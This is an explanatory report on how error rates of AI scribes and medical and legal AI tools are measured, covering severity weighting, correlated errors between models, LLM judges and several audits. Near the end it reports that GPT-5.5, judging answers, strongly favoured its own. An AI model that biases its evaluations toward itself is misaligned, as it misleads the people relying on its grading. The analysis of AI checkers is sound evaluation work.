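| GEORGE | 34% | 55% | 64% | 33% |
| K-means | 5% | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 25% | 7% | 0% |

CB-SLICE did best, but it works only on models that first identify named features, such as a bird's size, and then use them to reach an answer. The table shows its results on one such model and the other methods' results on an ordinary neural network. A hospital that buys a closed product could not apply CB-SLICE directly. Domino groups images using a separate, public model, so it is closer to what an outsider could use.

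Even these scores are inflated, because the researchers knew the weak subsets and could pick the group that matched each one best. Someone testing an unfamiliar tool may get up to 20 groups without knowing which of them reflect real weaknesses.

### Checking whether a pattern is real

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such groups. They showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. They then found new photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those than on other photographs of the same object. Students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time with groups from Domino, 49% with groups from a second method, PlaneSpot,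 and 35% with a random selection of errors. Only Domino was clearly better than the random selection.

Groups that looked coherent were no more likely to reveal a real weakness. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the student's description, 60% of descriptions were correct, against 61% overall for the two methods. This is likely because the methods favour errors. They may collect the few snowy photographs that a detector got wrong and leave out the many it got right, which makes snow look like the problem. Anyone who finds a pattern this way should test it on new cases before warning users about it.

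Chance can also produce patterns, especially when a tester tries many explanations and reports the most striking. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes that the tester list possible explanations before looking at the errors, for example that long questions are harder. Using half of the cases, the tester then compares error rates between cases with and without each property. Shuffling the "long" and "short" labels many times shows how large a gap can arise by chance. An explanation is confirmed only if its gap is clearly larger than the shuffled gaps and appears again in the other half of the cases.

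On 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables, the check confirmed a pattern the researchers had built in. The model failed 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest. On samples from two public benchmarks, the check confirmed none of the 48 explanations the researchers tried.

That second result does not show that the errors were random. In simulations with samples of these sizes (115 to 160 questions), the method confirmed a real gap of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed gaps 80% of the time only when they were about 36 points or more. The legal study was not much larger, at 202 questions, so a test of that size could easily miss a moderate weakness.

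### Grading severity

Reviewers usually grade each error's severity on a scale with written definitions, as Draper and colleagues did for clinical notes. These grades can reverse a comparison based on error rates alone. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested an AI system that answers questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The system was wrong on 12.2% of questions, while experts disagreed on 13.6%. But 33 of the system's 57 errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the 64 disagreements between experts.

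*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of severity among these. Its latest version includes tests from May and June 2026. The researchers took 100 real requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed details to protect the patients. They also wrote ten variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 test items.

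Each case had a list of things a doctor might plausibly do, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. The lists contained 4,249 actions in all. Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9 on whether its benefits outweighed its harms. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counted as an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. A language model then compared each AI answer with the list.

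Wu and colleagues tested 20 general or medical language models and four specialised clinical tools that search medical sources. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than no advice. The more useful comparison is with what doctors would have done without AI. In a randomised study of 101 generalist doctors, those with AI help wrote better plans than those without, but often left out good recommendations the AI had made.

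These rates measure potential harm, assuming a doctor follows the answer as a complete plan. The marking was also strict, often counting an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well arrange unprompted. Omissions could therefore account for a smaller share of harm in practice. Wu and colleagues ran most of the tests through APIs. When they typed the 100 original cases into clinical products by hand, the products scored lower than their APIs in every available comparison, although the tests took place on different dates.

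### Weighing severe errors against minor ones

Once reviewers have graded the errors, someone has to decide how many minor errors are as bad as one severe error. Suppose tool A makes 19 minor errors and 1 severe error per 100 answers, and tool B makes 4 of each. If a severe error counts w times as much as a minor one, A scores 19 + w and B scores 4 + 4w.

| Weight of a severe error | Tool A | Tool B | Worse tool |
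|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | A |
| 5 | 24 | 24 | Equal |
| 10 | 29 | 44 | B |
| 24 | 43 | 100 | B |

A is worse if all errors count equally, but B is worse once a severe error counts more than five times as much as a minor one. In the myeloma study, the system does worse than the experts once a significant error counts more than about 1.3 times as much as an insignificant one.

The right weight for an error depends on how bad people consider its outcome, so no test can show what it should be. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24 in their overall score. They chose these weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of the models. This stability makes the ranking more dependable, but it isn't evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

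The organisation that uses the tool should set the weights, together with the people who bear the consequences. In a hospital, that means clinicians and patients. A supplier should not do it alone, since it could pick weights that favour its own product. Whoever sets the weights should fix them before seeing any results, and publish the number of errors at each level of harm so that others can apply different weights.

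### Do different tools make the same errors?

Having a second tool check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

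*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, better than the average model (about 75%) but worse than the best one (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

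Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much shared errors weaken a check. If two tools wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the first tool accepts 5% of false statements and the checker accepts 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both accept 0.5%, so the checker catches 90% of the first tool's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of the models they tested. With that correlation, both tools accept about 2.1%, and the checker catches only 57% of the first tool's errors. In the worst case, the checker accepts every false statement that the first tool accepts.

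Choosing a checker from a different family of models may not help much, and the checker's accuracy matters at least as much as who made it. In the same study, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but both models in a pair accepted a false statement 8.9% of the time. Same-family pairs did so 9.8% or 8.4% of the time, depending on how the researchers read the models' internal signals.

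Adding more checkers also brings limited gains. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a panel of nine LLM judges, which are language models that mark the output of other AI systems. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test's roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

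Some evidence supports mixing models. In the NOHARM study, having a model from another company review an answer improved the overall score by 2.6 percentage points more than having a model review its own answer, although the choice of final reviewer mattered more.

Most of this research compares models rather than finished products. Two legal tools may share fewer errors than their underlying models if they search different databases, and two products built on the same model could share more. To measure this overlap, a buyer can have people grade both tools on the same cases and count how many of the first tool's severe errors the second one catches.

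## How much does an error rate depend on who counts the errors?

Two teams can review the same outputs and arrive at very different error rates because they use different reviewers, instructions or thresholds for what counts as an error. These choices make up the counting method. AI scribes are a good case for studying its effect because several groups have audited them, and one has measured how much the count changes when only the instructions change.

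### An audit of three AI scribes

*One note in three*, published in August 2026, compares three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. The research team, led by Sebastian Fox of the company Composo, does not name the products and calls them A, B and C. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C received audio. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats. The three scribes produced 565 notes in all.

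Language models did the counting, in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one known kind of failure, and the twelfth looked for anything else. They produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model's importance ratings removed the minor candidates, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. Where they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

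This left 618 verified errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27% to 36%). The 618 include repeats, because two searches could report the same mistake. One attempt to merge the repeats left about 265 distinct errors, and another left between 352 and 529. Repeats don't affect the share of notes with an error, so that share is the better figure to quote.

That share ranged from 21% for scribe A to 42% for scribe C, but this is not a fair ranking because A worked from a transcript and didn't have to recognize speech. The share also ranged from 43% on the British recordings to 14% on one group of consultations that the team wrote, so a different mix of consultations would have given a different overall rate.

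### What the scribes got wrong

An algorithm sorted most of the errors into 17 groups. These are the six largest:

| Group | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | A patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and the note lists nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | The patient's name is inaudible, and the note calls them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
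| Missing diagnosis | 53 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, and the note gives the advice without the diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific calendar date |
| Examinations on remote consultations | 42 | The doctor says that they cannot examine the patient by telephone, and the note has an examination section describing the rash |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | The patient still has to book a heart tracing, and the note records it as performed that day |

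Some of these errors could do serious harm. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. Staff who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The size of a group can mislead, though. The 42 examination errors came from only ten consultations and amount to about 13 distinct mistakes. All 53 missing diagnoses came from scribe A, probably because of how it lays out its notes. A smaller group of 11 errors came from one consultation. The doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two products recorded the thumb splint as fitted.

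None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

### The same candidates under different instructions

To measure the effect of the instructions, the team took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. The strict instruction had told the model to reject a candidate whenever it could defend doing so. The new, lenient one told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same. The team had also saved each model's separate verdicts from the original review, so it could compare four counts:

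| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the same notes contained an error. Under the lenient instruction, Claude Opus 5 upheld every candidate it had upheld before and 902 more, so the two reviews differ only in their threshold for counting something as an error.

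The count also depended on the model. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Combining the two models gave nearly the same count as GPT-5.5 alone, so a supplier's use of a panel is little assurance that its count is balanced.

Information under the wrong heading is an example of how the instruction affects the error count. The strict panel upheld 4% of these candidate errors, and the lenient review upheld 89%. A reviewer looking for a reason to reject such an error can say that the information is in the note, but a doctor might well want to move it.

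Comparisons between products also changed. The share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one. Scribes B and C also swapped places in the ranking.

*One note in three* reports that researchers at two suppliers have found similar effects in their own products. When Vachhani and colleagues (2026) accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported, the share of notes counted as having a "hallucination" fell from 35% to 9%. In a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), an automated reviewer found errors in 24% of notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6%.

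No independent fact determines which of these rates is correct. A buyer worried about indisputable mistakes would probably want a strict count, while a buyer estimating how much doctors will have to correct would probably want a lenient count. Either rate is useful if the supplier publishes the counting instructions with it.

### Checks by clinicians, and the audit's limits

Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. Fox, the lead author and a physician, agreed with 20 of 21 verified errors. A clinician from outside the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. The panel seems to have wrongly upheld few errors, but with samples this small, the true share of correct findings could be as low as about 76%.

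The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors, so their judgments were closer to the lenient standard than to the strict one. They may also have tended to accept whatever they saw, since together they rejected only one item in 46.

The count leaves out any error that the twelve searches missed, and nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the importance filter removed. The team ran the panel only once, so a repeat might give a somewhat different total. The team also had no notes written by doctors for comparison and did not test how many of the errors a doctor would catch before signing.

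Composo sells evaluation tools, so it stands to gain if buyers conclude that scribes need careful evaluation. The team used none of the company's products in the audit and released its prompts, verdicts and list of errors. Others can therefore repeat the method on any scribe they have access to, but they cannot check the figures for A, B and C because the team withheld the notes and the names.

### Counting tools instead of notes

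An error count can also change with the unit counted. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the province chose AI scribes for its health professionals. The procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. They found inaccuracies in the notes from all 20 suppliers the agency later approved. Nine tools fabricated information, such as a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned, and twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

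The Auditor General found that 17 of the 20 tools missed key details about the patients' mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. News coverage such as Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) used the higher figure. Both figures are correct. If they use the same definition of a missed detail, 11 tools failed exactly one test and six failed both, so 23 of the 40 notes, or 58%, missed key details.

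The rate per note is the most useful of the three because it does not depend on how many tests each tool took. A tool that misses something in half its notes has a 75% chance of failing at least one test out of two, and a 99.9% chance of failing at least one out of ten. Its chance of failing every test falls from 25% with two tests to 0.1% with ten. An evaluator could make the same tools look terrible or nearly perfect by adding tests and choosing which of these two figures to report.

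The figures for fabrications and wrong drugs are also counts of tools, and the Auditor General gives no breakdown by note. All the tools processed the same recordings, so one unclear drug name could account for all 12 wrong drugs.

The accuracy of suppliers' notes had little influence on which suppliers won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 available points, or 4%, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. Suppliers needed 371 points overall but had no minimum for accuracy, so one could have scored zero for accuracy and still qualified. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Supply Ontario also did not require results from bias tests.

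The suppliers produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. As the Auditor General of Ontario points out, a supplier could still have processed a recording several times and submitted the best note. If any did, the results make their tools look better than they are. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations, but it rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight.

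Several people in Canadian health care objected that the tests were out of date. Will Falk, a consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that the tests covered scribes from 2024 and that better ones had appeared since. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, made the same point and added that doctors remain responsible for checking each note.

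The objection is fair about the numbers, which are not a good basis for choosing a scribe in late 2026. But Fox's team found wrong drugs and invented findings in notes from the summer of 2026, so newer tools still make these kinds of error. The point about checking is weaker than it sounds, because Ontario had issued guidelines on reviewing the notes but did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had done so.

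### Why audits disagree about omissions

Audits with human reviewers give a different picture of which errors are most common. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had junior doctors read scripts of consultations aloud to two commercial scribes and then mark errors in the draft notes. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 simulated visits to five scribes and graded the notes against a checklist of key facts. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, had earlier given transcripts to ChatGPT-4, which is a general chat system and not a scribe. In all three, omissions made up most of the errors:

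| Audit | How reviewers found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Doctors who had just read the script reviewed the note | 83% and 54% (two products) |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders used a checklist of key facts | 76% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | Graders used a checklist of key facts | 86% |
| Draper and colleagues | Reviewers compared the note with a transcript | 84% |
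| *One note in three* | Language models proposed errors and rejected doubtful ones | 23% |

Checklists make omissions easier to catch than inventions. Every item missing from the note counts as an omission, but graders may overlook an invention unrelated to any item. Anderson and colleagues also reused the cases and checklists from the ChatGPT-4 study, so the high shares of omissions in those two audits are not independent evidence.

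The strict instruction in Fox's audit had the opposite effect, reducing the count of omissions more than the count of fabrications. A reviewer can nearly always argue that a doctor might reasonably have left a fact out, but it is much harder to defend including one that nobody mentioned. The panel upheld only 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions, compared with 24.6% of those from the search for fabrications. If the panel had upheld both at the higher rate, the search for omissions would have yielded about 315 verified errors instead of 78, and omissions would have been the largest class.

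The panel also treated a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, ten were rejected for this reason. Some other audit schemes would count a fact as missing if it was not in the section where a doctor would look for it.

Real differences between products also affect error rates. The error rates of the two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested differed by 29 percentage points under the same reviewers. The type of input a tool receives matters too. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe with access to video wrongly stated or added content 36 times and made only 10 omissions.

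Even when two audits agree on what an omission is, they may divide by different totals. Anderson and colleagues found that scribes omitted or misreported 26% of the items on their checklists, while Kernberg and colleagues counted 23.6 errors per case. Neither figure can be compared with the share of notes that contain an error. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) measured that share in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In their pilot, doctors checked 356 drafts from their own clinics and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%.

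In Fox's audit, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission, which is close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found. The agreement may be partly luck, because the methods had little in common. Taylor and colleagues asked doctors whether the draft left out anything they would have written themselves. The doctors typically answered about four hours after the visit, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the delay could have affected the answers.

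Omissions are probably the most common error in most scribes' notes, since human reviewers keep finding this across different products and methods. Their share of all errors varies too much with the method to be useful for comparing products.

### Agreement between reviewers

If two reviewers often disagree about the same outputs, an error rate from either of them is hard to rely on. But the share of outputs on which they agree can be high for uninteresting reasons. In Fox's audit, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 agreed on 86% of candidates. Both models rejected most of what they saw, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

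kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here it is (0.86 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 0.44, which is only moderate.

The definition of agreement also needs checking. Anderson and colleagues report 98.1% agreement between two clinicians on how much harm each error could do, on a scale from 0 to 4. They counted two scores no more than one point apart as agreement. A 1 and a 2 therefore counted as agreement, even though the study classes scores below 2 as low risk and scores of 2 or more as moderate to severe.

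Written criteria seem to increase agreement between graders. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to the scribe audit, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models grade the importance of clinical details. Kappa between two models was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them, but the second figure came from a different pair of models and a different set of details, so the criteria may not account for the whole increase.

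Clinicians do not always agree on what counts as an error. *One note in three* cites a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. They agreed at only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa's. A single clinician's verdict is therefore an unreliable reference standard, so it is worth having at least two people mark some of the same outputs.

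Rating a note's overall quality does not avoid the problem. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rates six scribes' notes "good" or "excellent", yet the evaluators found omissions with every scribe. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* covers a study in which raters scored notes on a back pain case out of 50, without knowing who or what had written them. Notes by people averaged 43.8 and notes by AI scribes 20.3, but a doctor could not learn from these averages which errors to look for. Scores on such scales can also depend heavily on the rater. When Walker and colleagues (2017) had raters score 220 emergency notes twice on a similar scale, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.07.

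### Language models as judges

Having clinicians read every note is slow and expensive, so suppliers and researchers increasingly use LLM judges. In Fox's audit, finding and reviewing the candidate errors in all 565 notes cost about $530 in model fees. LLM judges also produce some rankings of clinical question-answering tools. Readers need to know which errors an LLM judge tends to miss before they trust its count.

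Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a checked note and a copy with one deliberate error. In 298 pairs the copy left out a fact, and in 202 it added or changed one. The team tried eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model. The versions differed in whether the prompt covered missing information, whether the output was a verdict or a score, and whether the judge ran once or eight times.

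When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges rated the flawed copy below the original 79% to 94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would have achieved 50%. (These figures count a tie as half a success.)

In real use, a judge sees one note and has no correct copy to compare it with. The two versions of the judge that caught the most omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the correct notes. The other six flagged less than 10% of the notes with omissions and about the same share of correct notes.

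Omissions are probably harder for the judge to catch than invented sentences because they leave no text to look up in the transcript. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One method of this kind caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, especially when the missing fact also appeared in another section of the note.

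Fox and colleagues had the eight judges answer without reasoning first, to match the costs and response times that companies accept in practice. A Gemini-based judge that was allowed some reasoning caught about 20% of notes with omissions while wrongly flagging no more than 4%. Like the other eight, it was much better at spotting additions than omissions. Newer models with more time to reason might narrow that gap, but a supplier should demonstrate this on its own notes.

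Doctors also miss many errors, but they don't seem to miss omissions more than other kinds. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in the companion paper, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. So a supplier that switches from human reviewers to an LLM judge could report a lower omission rate even if the notes were no better.

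### Correcting a count for the judge's own errors

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, a tester can correct its count. The flagged outputs include some that really contain an error and some false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

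Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 15% of a scribe's notes. The true error rate is then 0.05 ÷ 0.7, or about 7%. Out of 1,000 notes, about 71 contain an error. The judge flags 57 of those and 93 of the 929 correct notes, for a total of 150. The uncorrected rate is therefore about twice the true one, and 93 of the 150 flags are wrong.

When a judge misses many errors, the correction can raise the rate instead. If the more cautious of Fox and colleagues' two fact-listing methods flagged 10% of notes, the true share with an omission would be (0.10 − 0.027) ÷ (0.246 − 0.027), or 33%. If the other method flagged 10%, the true share would be about 12%. Two suppliers using different judges could therefore publish the same rate even though one product omits facts nearly three times as often as the other.

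The correction becomes unreliable when a judge flags bad outputs only slightly more often than good ones. One of the simple judges flagged 40.3% of notes with omissions and 31.8% of correct ones. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, 0.085, so a change of one percentage point in the overall flagged rate moves the corrected error rate by about 12 points.

Even with a good judge, small errors in the estimated specificity have a large effect when true errors are rare. If the tester measured the specificity of 0.9 on 200 correct notes, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.86 to 0.94. In the example with 15% of notes flagged, that uncertainty alone would put the true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 12%. The formula can even give a negative rate. If the same judge flagged only 8% of notes, the result would be −3%, either by chance or because the judge's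 specificity on these notes was above 0.9.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can also differ between sets of notes. When Fox and colleagues moved their judges from the test pairs to real scribe notes, none of the flagging thresholds carried over. A tester should therefore measure both figures on the product's own notes, by having people mark a random sample of the notes the judge flagged and another of those it did not. The corrected rate will still reflect how strictly those people mark, so the result should be reported with the instructions they were given.

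## Do specialised tools make fewer errors than general chat systems?

Published comparisons give conflicting results. In law, specialised tools and ChatGPT were similarly accurate. In medicine, two studies from June 2026 compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It beat all three in one study and lost to all three in the other.

### Law: the Vals study

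The most direct comparison in law is *VLAIR*, which the US testing company Vals AI published in October 2025. It compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and practising lawyers. Large law firms supplied 200 questions about US law and reference answers. Vals AI later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

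The legal products and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, while the lawyers scored 71%. The legal products averaged 76% for the quality of their sources and ChatGPT averaged 70%, according to LawSites, a legal technology blog.

These percentages are shares of the available points, not the share of answers that were right. For accuracy, a correct answer with at most minor omissions earned three points, one with small errors earned two, a correct conclusion with serious errors earned one, and a wrong answer or no answer earned none. A tool that was asked 100 questions would score 80% if 80 answers earned three points and the other 20 earned none. It would get the same score with no wrong answers if 40 earned three points and 60 earned two.

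The lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products, despite a lower average score. Vals AI thinks the lawyers' answers were shorter and more often left out part of the model answer. The lawyers may therefore have given fewer wrong answers than the tools that outscored them. On one question, about suing in California after a sale through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers recognised that the sale was of securities and scored 100%. The AI products treated it as a real estate question or cited the wrong provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%.

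Midpage failed to answer 11 questions properly, three because of technical faults and eight because it could not find the right documents. ChatGPT also could not find the right documents for eight questions, and Alexi could not for two. Counsel Stack had four technical faults. When ChatGPT could not find a source, it often answered from its general knowledge, which earned it some points.

Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that covered more than one jurisdiction, and only ChatGPT's score did not fall. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT handles such questions better, because one failure can change the average a lot when there are so few questions. For example, Counsel Stack timed out on a survey of all 50 states, and a single zero among 14 questions lowers an average of 80% by nearly six points.

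ChatGPT's sources were better than the legal products' only on questions that needed the latest information. ChatGPT searches the open web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases. One question was which states make hospitals use a standard application form for financial help. ChatGPT found the two states whose laws were still in force, though it cited only an article. None of the legal products found all the relevant states.

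### How supplier consent shaped the sample

Vals AI tests a product only with its supplier's approval and lets the supplier withdraw it before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in. vLex agreed to take part, then withdrew, telling LawSites that the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one large supplier took part but did not want its results made public. LexisNexis had also opted out of an earlier Vals report, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

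Withdrawing tools from a comparison can change its result even if every published score is correct. Suppose five legal tools score 86%, 82%, 78%, 74% and 70%, an average of 78%. If the two lowest-scoring tools are withdrawn before publication, the published average is 82%. A general system that scores 80% would beat the average of all five tools but fall below the published average.

The published averages in the Vals study probably overstate how well legal tools perform as a group, and they don't cover the products most lawyers use. The missing scores may still have been good. Artificial Lawyer suggests a market leader has more to lose from finishing even one point behind a rival, and some suppliers complain that results are out of date by the time they appear. OpenAI could have withdrawn ChatGPT too.

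In 2024, Magesh and colleagues found that GPT-4 hallucinated more often than the market leaders' legal tools. Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI told Artificial Lawyer that general models have since become much better at using the web and hallucinate less. That would explain why ChatGPT had caught up on accuracy by July 2025, when Vals AI collected its answers.

### Medicine: doctors prefer the specialised tool

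OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions with references to the medical literature. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study used 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, such as whether oral fluconazole is safe in pregnancy. The graders were 149 practising physicians, who received questions from their own specialties. For each question, they saw unlabelled answers from two of the four systems side by side and judged which was better on five measures.

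The researchers summarised these judgements as a win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ number of comparisons

If doctors prefer a system's answer in 45 of 100 comparisons, prefer its rival's in 15 and call 40 equal, its win difference is 30 percentage points. That is roughly how OpenEvidence did against GPT-5.5 on accuracy. The averages against all three rivals were:

| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
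|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

The win difference ranks the answers but doesn't give an error rate for any system. Each row adds up to zero, apart from rounding, because one system's win is another's loss, and this would be true however accurate the four systems were. A lead of 25 points on accuracy could mean that the rivals made dangerous mistakes, or that they were slightly less precise. The win difference also depends on which rivals take part, and OpenEvidence's average would have been lower without GPT-5.5.

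When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" ratings as wins, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from about 25 points to 10, so much of its advantage came from answers that doctors considered only somewhat better. It still led on accuracy, though by smaller margins, both when its answer was the shorter one and among doctors without an OpenEvidence account.

Doctors who rated the same pair did not agree closely. The reported agreement is about 75%, but this counts ratings one step apart on the five-step scale as the same. Weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the measures and only 0.09 on ease of checking.

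In the main analysis, doctors saw the answers without citations, so they had to judge source quality from whatever sources the text mentioned. About a third of the doctors also saw citations, and in that group OpenEvidence's lead on source quality was larger, at 59 points. But citations can reveal which tool an answer came from, so some of the larger lead may come from doctors recognising a tool they like.

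OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed the analysis in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. The company could therefore influence the selection of questions and doctors much more than the statistics. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts.

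### How LLM judges ranked the same answers

Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs the doctors had seen. The models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but often ranked the other three differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness.

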